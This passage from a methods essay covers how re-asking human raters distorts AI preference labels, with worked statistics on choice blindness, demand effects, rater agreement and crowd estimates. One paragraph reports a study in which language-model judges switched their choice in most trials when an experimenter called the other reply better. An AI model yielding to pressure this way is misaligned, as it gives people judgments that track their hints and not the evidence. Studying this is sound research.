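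Paying participants according to their choices should also discourage compliance, but only if complying costs them something. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid participants this way, but no lottery paid more than $30, and many choices were probably between lotteries that participants valued almost equally. Someone who switches between two such lotteries gives up very little.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that have people endorse rules before choosing from those that confront people with their choices afterwards. It notes that both involve some form of education or "preaching". This makes it hard to rule out completely that people are just complying. Researchers can still measure compliance by preaching the opposite and seeing how many people agree, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did.

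The same test would help with chatbot interviews. A developer could randomly assign raters to a chatbot that suggests brevity as a standard or to one that suggests thoroughness, then have different interviewers ask about new outputs a month later. If the raters had real preferences beforehand, many should have rejected the suggestion that didn't fit, and the two groups should give similar answers. If they were only complying, they should gradually stop applying the suggested standard once the chatbot is gone. If each group still applies the standard its chatbot suggested, the interviews created preferences, and a plain retest would miss this because it would show only that those preferences were stable.

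## How asking again distorts the answer

A chatbot interviewer can give a rater a standard they didn't already have, but simpler features of asking again can also change the result. The choice of which raters to ask again can change the result even if nobody's preference changes.

### Asking only the raters who disagreed

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies and each has an 80 percent chance of choosing A. On average, 80 choose A and 20 choose B. The developer thinks A is clearly better, so she asks only the 20 who chose B to look again. They still have an 80 percent chance of choosing A, so about 16 of them switch. If she keeps their new answers, support for A rises from 80 to about 96 percent. This rise could occur without any reflection, so it doesn't show that reflection changed the raters' minds.

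| Raters asked again | Switch to A | Switch to B | Support for A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 who chose B | 16 | 0 | 96% |
| The 80 who chose A | 0 | 16 | 64% |
| All 100 | 16 | 16 | 80% |

Support always moves away from the answer that the developer questioned. The false shift also carries over into training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 80 percent support puts A's score 1.4 points above B's, and 96 percent puts it 3.2 points above. If the raters had chosen at random, asking those who chose B again would have raised support for A from 50 to 75 percent and given A a lead of 1.1 points, even though the raters had no preference.

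This is easy to do by accident. A developer checking labels for quality will naturally send back to raters the ones that disagree with the majority or with an expert, because those are more likely to be mistakes. Even if she is right, the corrected labels will exaggerate how strongly people prefer A.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar error by psychologists. In a standard experiment, people rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, then rated everything again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, so researchers concluded that choosing something makes people like it more.

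Chen and Risen repeated this with paintings, but a second group gave both sets of ratings before choosing. That group's ratings spread apart in the same way, even though they hadn't chosen yet. Random error can explain this. If someone truly prefers one painting but rates the two equally, an error has probably hidden her preference. Her second ratings contain new errors, so her preference tends to reappear, and her choice tends to agree with it. A developer who groups raters by their final answer, then checks whether they moved towards it, will find movement for the same reason.

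The remedy is to ask a random sample of all the raters again. In a random sample of 25, about 20 will have chosen A and five B, and about four should switch in each direction. If the developer wants to hear from more of the dissenters, she can ask all 20 of them and a random quarter of the 80 who chose A, then count each rater from the A group four times. She will see about 16 switches to A and four to B, and those four will count as 16.

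### What raters remember

Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it can lower the flip rate a great deal. If they make up a share m of the group, and the rest judge afresh, then

flip rate = (1 − m) × 2p(1 − p)

Suppose each rater leans 80 to 20 between two answers. If half of the raters remember their first answer and repeat it, 16 percent of all raters will change their answer when asked again, instead of the 32 percent expected if nobody remembered. An experimenter who didn't allow for memory would conclude that the raters lean 91 to 9. Even raters who choose by coin toss would seem to lean 85 to 15 if half of them remembered.

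Raters who have changed their minds may repeat their old answer to avoid looking careless, and paid raters might worry that changing it would lose them work.

A first answer can even create a preference. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense symbols. The experimenters then told people which destination they had "chosen", and people rated it higher than before. Some of these changes were still present three years later.

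The effect is usually small, averaging 0.26 standard deviations across four studies that avoided the problem Chen and Risen identified. But a rater who picks B by accident might come to favour B slightly, and a long delay between answers won't necessarily undo that. A comparison with new raters might not reveal the effect, because 80 percent of the group would still choose A even if everyone became attached to their first answer. So the flip rate in a plain retest is more likely to understate than overstate how much the raters would have wavered without the first question, unless something else about the retest pushes them to change.

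### Choice blindness

Some raters don't remember their first answer and rely on the experimenter to tell them what it was. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people judging AI outputs for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the alternative.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. Ten of the comparisons were each followed by a page that showed one reply and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the reply was the one they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent.

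One participant had chosen a reply that explained the name "morning star" for Lucifer by referring to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second reply for "specific and accurate information".

Such cases were a minority. Wu classified the explanations by which reply they drew on:

| Explanation | Number | Share of swaps |
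|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the reply shown | 42 | 21% |
| Drew on the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 explanations in the second row are the clearest evidence of people justifying a choice they hadn't made. In the 69 explanations in the third row, participants instead described the merits of the reply they had chosen, perhaps because they remembered it and barely read the new page, or because they noticed the swap and assumed the website had made a mistake.

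Participants sometimes notice a swap without being counted as detecting it. Nine who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports a similar pattern for choices about investments and pensions. Among responses from people who hadn't detected a swap, 62 percent still reflected the original preference and only 20 percent implied a significant change.

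Wu argues that this distinction doesn't matter for training, because someone who notices a swap but stays silent produces the same corrupted label. That would be true if the swapped reply replaced the original in the data, but in ordinary rating work the developer has the rater's choice before asking for an explanation. The 91 percent also doesn't measure how many labels are unstable, because participants never chose between the two replies again.

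Another reason for caution is that the study is a preprint by a single author, and language models did the initial classification of the explanations. The explanation page showed only one reply, whereas professional rating software often keeps both on screen. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1 percent of the time, so many of the choices may have mattered little to them.

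### False records and later choices

Johansson and colleagues asked 40 participants, mainly students, to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For six pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In half of these cases, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants rated both faces, and later chose again from all the pairs without any tricks.

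Participants chose the same face again 93.3 percent of the time after an ordinary trial, but only 56.6 percent of the time after a swap. When they hadn't detected the swap, the figure was 43.8 percent, so they usually chose the face they had originally rejected. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of being fooled, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to detect a swap and more likely to change their answer anyway. Comparing 93.3 with 56.6 percent avoids this problem because it includes every trial.

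Participants also spent longer looking at the rejected face when they had to explain why they had picked it. To test whether the extra looking time was the cause, a second experiment used two groups of 20 people. One group again received false records. The other held either the chosen or the rejected face for ten seconds, without the experimenter pretending they had chosen it.

| Group | Same choice after seeing the chosen face | Same choice after seeing the rejected face |
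|---|---|---|
| First experiment, false records | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Second experiment, false records | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Second experiment, no pretence | 88.3% | 78.3% |

Seeing the rejected face without any pretence lowered consistency by ten points, which could be due to chance. The false record lowered it by about 22 points. Extra exposure might therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all. The difference between 61.6 and 78.3 percent is barely statistically significant, and the test treats each person's three answers as independent.

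A software error could accidentally swap a rater's answers. Suppose the experimenter shuffles the positions of the replies so that raters won't recognise them, then adds a reminder that the rater "previously chose A". If A now refers to the other reply, the reminder is false, and some raters will follow it and seem to have changed their minds.

Hiding the first answer removes this risk and makes it harder for raters to repeat an answer just to be consistent. A reflective re-query that shows raters their own contradictions has to reveal that answer. The experimenter can then show the full text of both replies, ask the rater to confirm that the record is right, and repeat the comparison some weeks later without showing any record.

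### When a repeated question sounds like a correction

In conversation, people mostly repeat a question when they are unhappy with the first answer. A rater who sees the same pair again and is told to "please reconsider" may therefore conclude that she got it wrong and switch. This raises the flip rate, while remembering the first answer lowers it. The two effects can partly cancel out, leaving a flip rate that looks reasonable but doesn't measure either effect.

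In an informed re-query, raters can also guess how they are expected to change their answers. If the experimenter shows them a note saying that a reply's source is outdated, then asks for a new judgment, they can easily infer that they are supposed to judge the reply less favorably. Economists and psychologists call changes caused by such guesses demand effects.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured these effects by deliberately causing them. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. If any hidden pressure in the usual instructions is weaker than these hints, then the answer people would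 give without pressure lies between the two results.

These hints moved answers by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and by no more than 0.29 on any task. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour by giving more, or by giving less, answers moved by 0.6 standard deviations on average.

To see how this could affect preference labels, suppose raters' leanings follow a bell curve and 80 percent of raters favor A. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations towards B would reduce A's support to about 76 percent. A shift of 0.6 would reduce it to about 60 percent, which would look like a major discovery about what raters think.

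The smaller figure may be too low for re-queries. De Quidt and colleagues quote other economists' warning that demand effects are likely to be stronger when the same people take part in more than one condition of an experiment, because they can compare the conditions and guess the purpose. In an informed re-query, every rater sees the question both with and without the new facts.

A control group that answers twice without seeing the note corrects for only part of this distortion. Any pressure to change that comes from repeating the question should affect both groups, but the control group has no note to respond to. The experimenter could give its members an equally long note about something irrelevant to the choice, such as when each reply was written. They would then know that she expected them to read something, but not which reply she expected them to favour.

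She could also use de Quidt and colleagues' method directly. Before the second question, she would tell a random half of the raters that she expects most people to keep their answer, and tell the other half that she expects many to change it. If 30 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second change their answer, pressure probably isn't a serious problem. If the figures are 20 and 55 percent, she can't conclude much from the flip rate.

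Developers sometimes use language models instead of people as judges, and the models can be far more compliant. Wu asked 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, to choose between replies and then questioned them again. When the experimenter calmly told them they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected, nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of trials. When the experimenter stated their choice correctly but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched in 91.4 percent of trials. This median covers 13 models because an error in the instructions spoiled the test for the other two. A model's second answer under such pressure is therefore almost useless as evidence, though the result doesn't show how often people would yield to the same words.

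### Follow-up questions about prices

For decades, environmental economists have dealt with second answers that are inconsistent with the first. To estimate the value of things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake, they ask people whether they would pay a certain amount. One yes or no reveals very little, so many surveys then ask about a higher price if the person said yes, or a lower one if they said no.

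The second question names a different price, so this isn't strictly a re-query, but a person with a fixed value for the lake should still give two answers that agree with it. In *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, Cameron and Quiggin (1994) found that the values behind the first and second answers were highly correlated but "definitely not identical". They warned that treating them as identical can badly distort the estimates.

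The second answers also imply lower values on average. *Inconsistent responses in the dichotomous choice contingent valuation with follow-up questions* (Kang and Haab, 2006) reviews several explanations. Someone who has agreed to $10 and then hears $20 may suspect that the government wants more than the project costs and will waste the difference. Someone who has refused $20 and then hears $10 may suspect that the cheaper version is worse. Other respondents may think they are bargaining and refuse the second price to push it down. People may also judge the second price against the first, so that a rise puts them off but a reduction does not.

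In all of these explanations, respondents learn something from the second question that the researcher didn't mean to convey. The explanations are hard to confirm because random variation can also make second answers look lower. Suppose 70 percent of people would pay $10 and 40 percent would pay $20. Half of the sample is asked about $10 first, and the other half about $20 first. The table shows the expected answers, as a share of each half, in two cases, one where people have fixed values and one where they form a completely new value each time.

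| Answers | Fixed values | New value each time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to $20 when asked first | 40% | 40% |
| Yes to $10, then yes to $20 | 40% | 28% |
| Yes to $10, then no to $20 | 30% | 42% |
| No to $20, then yes to $10 | 30% | 42% |

If people form a new value each time they are asked, only 28 percent accept $20 as a follow-up, even though being asked again made nobody less willing to pay. Some of the people who would have accepted $20 the second time had already refused $10, so they were never asked about the higher price. This is another case of selective re-asking, because each person's first answer determines the second question.

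The last two rows are more useful. They match in both columns and would also match if people's values varied a little between answers. If "yes, then no" is more common than "no, then yes", the follow-up probably lowered people's values. Kang and Haab work through these comparisons and argue that most earlier explanations ignored random variation. When they applied their method to survey data, the pattern of inconsistency differed between surveys and even between prices in the same survey. They conclude that economists have greatly exaggerated the benefits of follow-up questions.

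Someone testing a chatbot might ask a rater who prefers reply A whether she would still prefer it if it were twice as long. She may take this as a hint that A is too short, or too long. A possible remedy, based on the valuation surveys, is to ask a random part of the sample the follow-up question first and compare their answers with the others'.

### Information from one side

A note can mislead raters even if every fact in it is true. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about replies A and B, all equally important, and five favour each reply. A rater who has an 80 percent chance of choosing A reads a note containing three of the facts, all favouring B. If each one multiplies her odds of choosing A by two-thirds, her chance of choosing A falls to 54 percent. If she had read all ten, it would still be 80 percent.

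A note biases raters towards whatever its writer chose to include. A plain control group won't reveal this bias, because the note did change people's judgments, but without bringing them closer to the judgments they would make with all the facts.

Language models make one-sided notes very easy to produce. If a developer asks a model to list the faults in reply A, it will probably find some, whether or not A is worse than B. The comparison is fairer if she also asks for the same number of faults in B, using the same instructions. Persuasive writing adds to the problem, and Wu cites research in which language models became substantially persuasive about politics after further training. A developer who tries several notes and keeps the one that changes the most answers may simply be choosing the most persuasive one.

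One test is to give half the raters a note that argues for reply A and the other half a note that argues for reply B. If each group moves towards the reply its note supports, the experiment has mostly measured persuasion. If both groups move towards A, the facts probably favour A, or the note for A was better argued.

To keep the information balanced, the experimenter should aim to include the facts that matter to the choice, whichever reply they favour. This doesn't require equal space for both sides of every question. If a television lacks 8K resolution, no one can honestly argue that it has it, and inventing an argument would only restore the buyer's false belief.

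### Tired raters and missing raters

Repeating comparisons makes a task longer. Amidei cites Krippendorff, an expert on the reliability of such judgments, who warns that retests can make people more careless and distracted, and lead them to relax their standards when tired.

Tiredness can also look like a change of opinion. Suppose each rater has an 80 percent chance of choosing A each time they are asked, but in the second round tiredness makes them click at random on a fifth of the comparisons. The flip rate rises only from 32 to 36 percent, which is easy to miss. But support for A falls from 80 to 74 percent, and an experimenter might think raters had come to like A less.

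A careless rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent if the replies stay in the same positions, but she will contradict herself about half the time if the experimenter shuffles them. A few comparisons with an obvious answer also help identify careless raters, because attentive raters should almost never get these wrong. Short sessions reduce carelessness, and repeats shouldn't all come at the end, when raters are most tired.

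If the second round takes place on another day, some raters won't come back. Suppose half of the raters flip 10 percent of the time and the other half flip 40 percent of the time, for a true average of 25 percent. If 80 percent of the steady raters return but only 40 percent of the unsteady ones do, the experimenter will measure a flip rate of 20 percent. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

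The bias can also run the other way, for example if the most thoughtful raters are too busy to return. In studies of real advice, the bias may depend on how the advice turned out. A buyer whose television disappointed her might ignore an invitation to rate the chatbot again, or be especially keen to complain.

An experimenter can calculate how much dropout could affect the flip rate. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters return and 12 of them change their answer, a flip rate of 20 percent. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the missing 40 would have changed, to 52 percent, if all of them would have. This range is usually too wide to be very useful, so it is better to collect some evidence before people leave. Repeating a few comparisons within the first session, as both kidney studies did, gives a short-term flip rate for those who later drop out. If that rate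 is similar to the rate for those who stay, dropout is less worrying.

### Designing a less distorted re-query

A developer could combine many of these remedies by mixing a random sample of last week's comparisons into this week's new ones. Raters would see the replies in shuffled order, without seeing their first choice, and answer the same question, worded the same way. She would avoid phrases like "are you sure" or "please reconsider". If she wanted to be open about the repeats, she could tell raters in the instructions that some comparisons may come up twice and that their answers don't have to match.

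Deciding how long to wait is harder. After a few minutes, many raters will remember what they chose. After several months, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, and many will have left. The retests described earlier didn't measure how quickly people forget a comparison. A developer could find out by asking raters, after their second answer, whether they recognise the pair and what they chose before. Discarding the pairs they recognise could make raters look less consistent than they are, because people may remember clear choices better than close ones.

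Raters should get the same pay and do the same amount of work whether they keep their answer or change it. A bonus for consistency rewards them for remembering their first answer, and a bonus for agreeing with an expert rewards them for guessing what the expert thinks. If they have to write an explanation only when they change their answer, some will keep an answer they no longer agree with to save time.

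Asking raters again after giving them new facts can't be discreet, because they know that someone gave them those facts for a reason. The experimenter can still include the important facts on both sides and leave out any recommendation. She should also compare these raters with others who saw an irrelevant note, because even a carefully balanced note about the facts will make some people think they ought to change their answer.

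## How to measure whether raters are independent

A rater may change her answer because she thinks the experimenter expects her to. She may also be influenced by other raters, the AI system she is judging, or her own earlier answer. Each influence needs its own measure, because someone who works alone at home may never see another rater's answers but still believe everything a chatbot tells her.

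### Agreement between raters

Developers usually report how often raters agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so they often correct for it with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 replies as harmful or harmless and agree on 80. If each marks half as harmful, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is 0.6. If each marks only 20 as harmful, they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa falls to about 0.38.

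Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the squared difference between two scores averages 1.5 for the same reply and 2.5 for scores drawn at random from the whole dataset, alpha is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4. Both measures are 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

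Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, with two students per pair. The students could choose either reply or neither. The two students gave the same answer on 59 percent of pairs. Kappa was 0.40, in a version that counts a 'neither' against a chosen reply as a smaller disagreement than two opposite choices. It rose to 0.64 when the researchers dropped the pairs with the largest disagreements. Dropping disagreements will raise agreement in any dataset, though the researchers take the increase as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality.

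Raters are independent, in the sense used here, if knowing one rater's answer doesn't help you predict another's once you know the right answer. A high kappa doesn't show this. Suppose two raters judge which of two replies is accurate, and each is right 80 percent of the time. Working separately, they agree on 68 percent of the pairs, and kappa is 0.36. If the second rater copies the first on half of the pairs, they agree on 84 percent and kappa rises to 0.68, although neither has become more accurate. Two independent raters who were each right 91 percent of the time would also agree on about 84 percent, so a developer can't tell from kappa alone whether the raters are very accurate or one is copying the other.

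Raters can agree for the wrong reasons without copying each other. Two television buyers who have both read the false reply about 8K will agree even if they have never met, and so will two raters who both mistake length for quality.

Language models are an extreme case. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had small models label the same pairs, taking the reply to which each model assigned the higher probability as its choice. Kappa between models was mostly above 0.8, even for two models from different companies. The models agreed with people much less. A developer who judged labels by agreement alone would have preferred the models' labels to the students'. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current ones.

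### Correlated errors

If the experimenter knows the right answers, she can check whether raters make their mistakes together. When two raters have the same error rate e, the correlation between their errors is

r = (share of questions both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

Two independent raters who are each wrong 20 percent of the time should both be wrong on 4 percent of the questions. When one of them is the copier, both are wrong on 12 percent, so r is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

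Raters' errors can be correlated without any copying, because raters tend to make more mistakes on hard questions. If raters are wrong on 5 percent of easy questions and 35 percent of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both, their errors will have a correlation of 0.14 even if they never communicate. An experimenter looking for copying should therefore compare raters on questions of similar difficulty.

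For most preference labels, nobody can calculate this correlation directly, because without a right answer there are no errors to correlate. If two raters both prefer the friendlier of two replies, they may share a bias or a reasonable taste. The experimenter might use the average of all raters as a substitute for the right answer, but the average includes any bias they all share. If every rater gives long replies ten extra points, the average for those replies is also ten points higher, so comparing raters with the average won't reveal the bias.

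A researcher can test whether raters' errors are independent in two ways. She can include comparisons with a checkable answer, such as whether a television has 8K, though raters who err independently about facts may still share a bias about tone. If she wants to know what a chatbot's users prefer, she can instead treat the average preference of a large, representative sample of users as the right answer. She might then find that raters hired from one city differ from that average in the same direction.

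### How many raters a group is worth

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of hiring more raters. If n raters have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times the variance of one rater's error. For independent raters it would be 1/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be just as precise:

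effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6.

| Correlation between errors | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, ninety more raters add about as much as one more independent rater. The developer would do better to spend the money finding people who make different mistakes.

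Kappa is easy to calculate but is a poor choice for r, because raters who agree because they are right would look dependent. The two independent raters who were each right 80 percent of the time had a kappa of 0.36. With that value as r, ten raters like them would count as 2.4, although their errors are unrelated and they should count as ten.

The formula also does not account for an error that every rater makes on every question. If all raters score every reply five points too high, the average will be five points too high no matter how many raters there are, even though their errors may be uncorrelated across questions.

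### When raters see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each estimate within 40 percent of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and no information about the others' answers on the remaining two.

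A few very high guesses distorted the ordinary averages. For example, the first guesses of the number of murders averaged 838, but the true number was 198. The researchers therefore averaged the logarithms of the guesses and converted the result back, which gave 174.

When people saw the others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's average barely became more accurate. They also became more confident than people who answered alone. In the groups that didn't see others' estimates, repeating the question had almost no effect on the spread of answers or on the average, so repetition can't explain the convergence.

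An identity helps show what was going on. With errors measured as squared distances,

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

Suppose three raters estimate how many of the 100 claims in a long AI-written report are accurate, and they say 60, 80 and 100 when the right number is 70. Their average is 80, which has a squared error of 100. The variance of their estimates is 267, so the average squared error of the individual estimates is 100 + 267 = 367. The raters then see each other's estimates and revise their own to 75, 80 and 85. The average is still 80, but the average squared error of the individual estimates has fallen to 117. The range of estimates no longer includes 70, so someone who relied on it would wrongly rule out the right number.

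Farrell objected that seeing others' estimates had made individuals more accurate, as it did for the three raters here. Lorenz's team accepted this in their *Reply to Farrell* (2011) and said the identity made it predictable. So a student whose own estimate has improved has some reason to feel more confident, but a developer who sees 12 similar, confident answers shouldn't treat them as 12 separate confirmations.

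Later research found that influence can also make a group more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) report that group estimates improved when people saw others' estimates in a decentralised network, where nobody is much more visible than anyone else. Their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017) explains that this can happen if the more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. The less accurate people then change their estimates more, moving towards the more accurate ones.

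The group's initial estimates also matter. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depended on these estimates in combination with how centralised the network was. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reached a similar view with a mathematical model, and called the question of whether influence helps or harms in general ill-defined.

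The questions in all of these experiments had right answers. With preferences, a developer can see raters converge but can't check whether they converged on anything better. She can at least have everyone answer privately before any discussion and keep those answers in case she wants to combine them later, because she can't recover independent answers once raters have influenced each other.

### One rater's two answers

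Developers sometimes average a rater's two answers to reduce random error. How much this helps depends on how independent the answers are. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016) describes a common explanation for why averaging helps, in which each guess is a draw from a range of guesses in the person's head. Averaging two draws cancels some of the random variation, but if the range is too high, the average will also be too high.

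In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Everyone answered, then unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 people guessing again immediately and 140 guessing again after the delay. In both experiments, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

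The published errors are enough to estimate how closely the two guesses' errors were related. Write E₁ and E₂ for the mean squared errors of the two guesses and E for that of their average. Then

r = (4E − E₁ − E₂) / (2√(E₁E₂))

This formula rightly counts a lasting misconception as a correlated error, because a second guess doesn't correct it. The last two columns of the table use this formula and the one for the effective number.

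| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Correlation | Two guesses count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 | 1.2 |

Asking someone twice was therefore worth only 10 to 30 percent more than asking once. Asking a second person would usually add more, but less than a fully independent rater would, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Even the 10 to 30 percent is probably too high, because people were told to give a different guess the second time, and some would otherwise have repeated their first.

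How much waiting helps is less clear. Vul and Pashler found that averaging a person's two guesses reduced error by 95 points relative to the first guess when the second came three weeks later, and by 47 when it came immediately. In Steegen and colleagues' replication, the reductions were 50 and 48. When the average was compared with the second guess instead, waiting had a significant benefit only in the replication. The correlations in the table are lower after three weeks in both experiments, but Steegen and colleagues recruited their two groups differently and didn't assign people to them at random.

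How the experimenter asks for the second guess may also matter. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports research by Gaertig and Simmons suggesting that making second-guessing more explicit can cancel the benefit of averaging the guesses.

When raters choose between two replies, an experimenter can estimate how often they repeat their first answer from memory by randomly varying the delay before asking again. Suppose 16 percent of answers change after ten minutes and 28 percent after three weeks. If raters have forgotten their first answers after three weeks and their opinions haven't shifted, then about 43 percent of the ten-minute answers (1 − 16/28) were repeated from memory. If opinions did shift, the true share is lower.

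Changing the question's format also makes it harder for raters to repeat an earlier answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students score replies one at a time, on a separate occasion from the comparisons. A student's scores agreed with her direct comparison in 60 percent of cases, counting a tie both times as agreement. This was hardly more than the 59 percent agreement between two different students. But the researchers suspect that the two formats measure somewhat different things, so a mismatch might come from the format rather than a new judgment.

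### Weight of advice

When a rater gives a score, receives advice and scores again, the standard measure of the adviser's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (advice − first score)

If a rater gives a reply 60 points, an AI critic suggests 80 and she changes her score to 70, the weight she gives its suggestion is 10/20, or 0.5. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* uses the same quantity to model how people revise their estimates when someone speaks. At a weight of 0, they ignore the speaker, and at 1 they adopt the speaker's estimate.

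The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first score. If the critic suggests 62 and the rater moves from 60 to 66, her weight is 3. If the critic also suggests 60, the weight is undefined. An experimenter should decide beforehand how to treat such cases.

The measure also needs a control group. Suppose the rater's scores for this reply average 70, but her first score happened to be 60. Her second score would average 70 even without advice, so she would appear to give the advice a weight of 0.5 even if she ignored it. A control group of raters with the same first score and no advice would show this effect, because their scores would also rise to 70 on average.

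When guesses range from tens to thousands, ordinary differences give too much importance to the largest numbers. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that people combine their own estimate with other people's by a weighted geometric mean, which means taking a weighted average of the logarithms. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 400 and settles on 200 has given the other guess a weight of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, but only 0.33 on the ordinary one. They used these weights to identify people who resist influence, in order to improve the group's estimate when most people share a bias.

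A rater can be right to give the critic's score a high weight. If she and the critic are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, averaging their scores is the best she can do. But the two then no longer count as independent judges, and if the critic is the AI system she is supposed to be judging, her score partly reflects the system's rating of its own work.

### Opposing information

The weight of advice doesn't distinguish a rater who follows good arguments from one who follows any argument. To tell them apart, the experimenter can use the test described earlier, in which half of the raters read a note in favor of reply A and the other half read a note in favor of reply B. She should assign the notes at random and make them equally well supported.

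Suppose 60 percent of raters choose reply A when they see no note, 80 percent choose it after a note for A, and 40 percent choose it after an equally good note for B. If a coin toss decides which note each rater sees, the 40-point gap between the last two groups measures how much the final answer depends on that toss. The gap would be zero if raters ignored the notes and 100 points if they always followed them. To detect a 20-point gap, such as 60 versus 40 percent, the experimenter would need about 100 raters in each group.

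Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims came close to this design, because its single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. Their figures imply that about 84 percent of final answers were right when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 38 percent when it argued against it. This 46-point gap is large, given that the true side should usually have had the better evidence.

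It is hard to make the two notes equal. The experimenter can match their length and number of facts, check that every fact is true, and ask other people to judge how strong each note is without telling them what the study is about. Using many comparisons and alternating which side gets the better writer helps even out any remaining difference.

A gap can also appear among raters who aren't gullible, because someone who has read three true facts in favour of B and knows nothing else has good reason to lean towards B. To tell whether the gap comes from missing facts or from deference, the experimenter can show each group the other note and ask again. If the gap closes, the raters were responding to the facts they had. If those who read the note for A first still favour A much more often than the other group, whoever reaches a rater first can partly determine her label.

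### Monitoring paid raters

Companies that buy preference labels mainly want to know whether raters are paying attention, so they usually have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this works poorly for preferences because a careful rater can disagree with the expert. On three of the four datasets they studied, even an ideal expert would need to check about 100 to 500 labels per rater to identify careless work reliably, and a company that could afford that might as well have experts do the rating.

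Liu and colleagues propose replacing the expert with a plain retest. In their model, a rater judges a share a of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. When she is careful, she contradicts herself with probability d/2. The chance that her two labels match is then

1/2 + a(1 − d)/2

If d is 0.1, a rater who is careful 95 percent of the time gives the same answer on 92.75 percent of repeats, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time does so on 86 percent. A company could tell them apart with about 180 repeats. If people split 75 to 25 on every comparison and the expert's label is a random draw with the same odds, then under the model the more careful rater would agree with the expert 61.9 percent of the time and the less careful one 60 percent. The company would need more than 5,000 checks to detect that difference.

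The advantage depends on knowing d. A rater who matches herself 80 percent of the time could be choosing at random on 40 percent of the comparisons (a = 0.6, d = 0). She could also be careful on every comparison but find 40 percent of them difficult (a = 1, d = 0.4). The kidney studies suggest the second case is realistic, because even attentive people often wavered on close calls. A company should therefore compare raters on the same repeated pairs, or it may penalize raters who were given harder ones.

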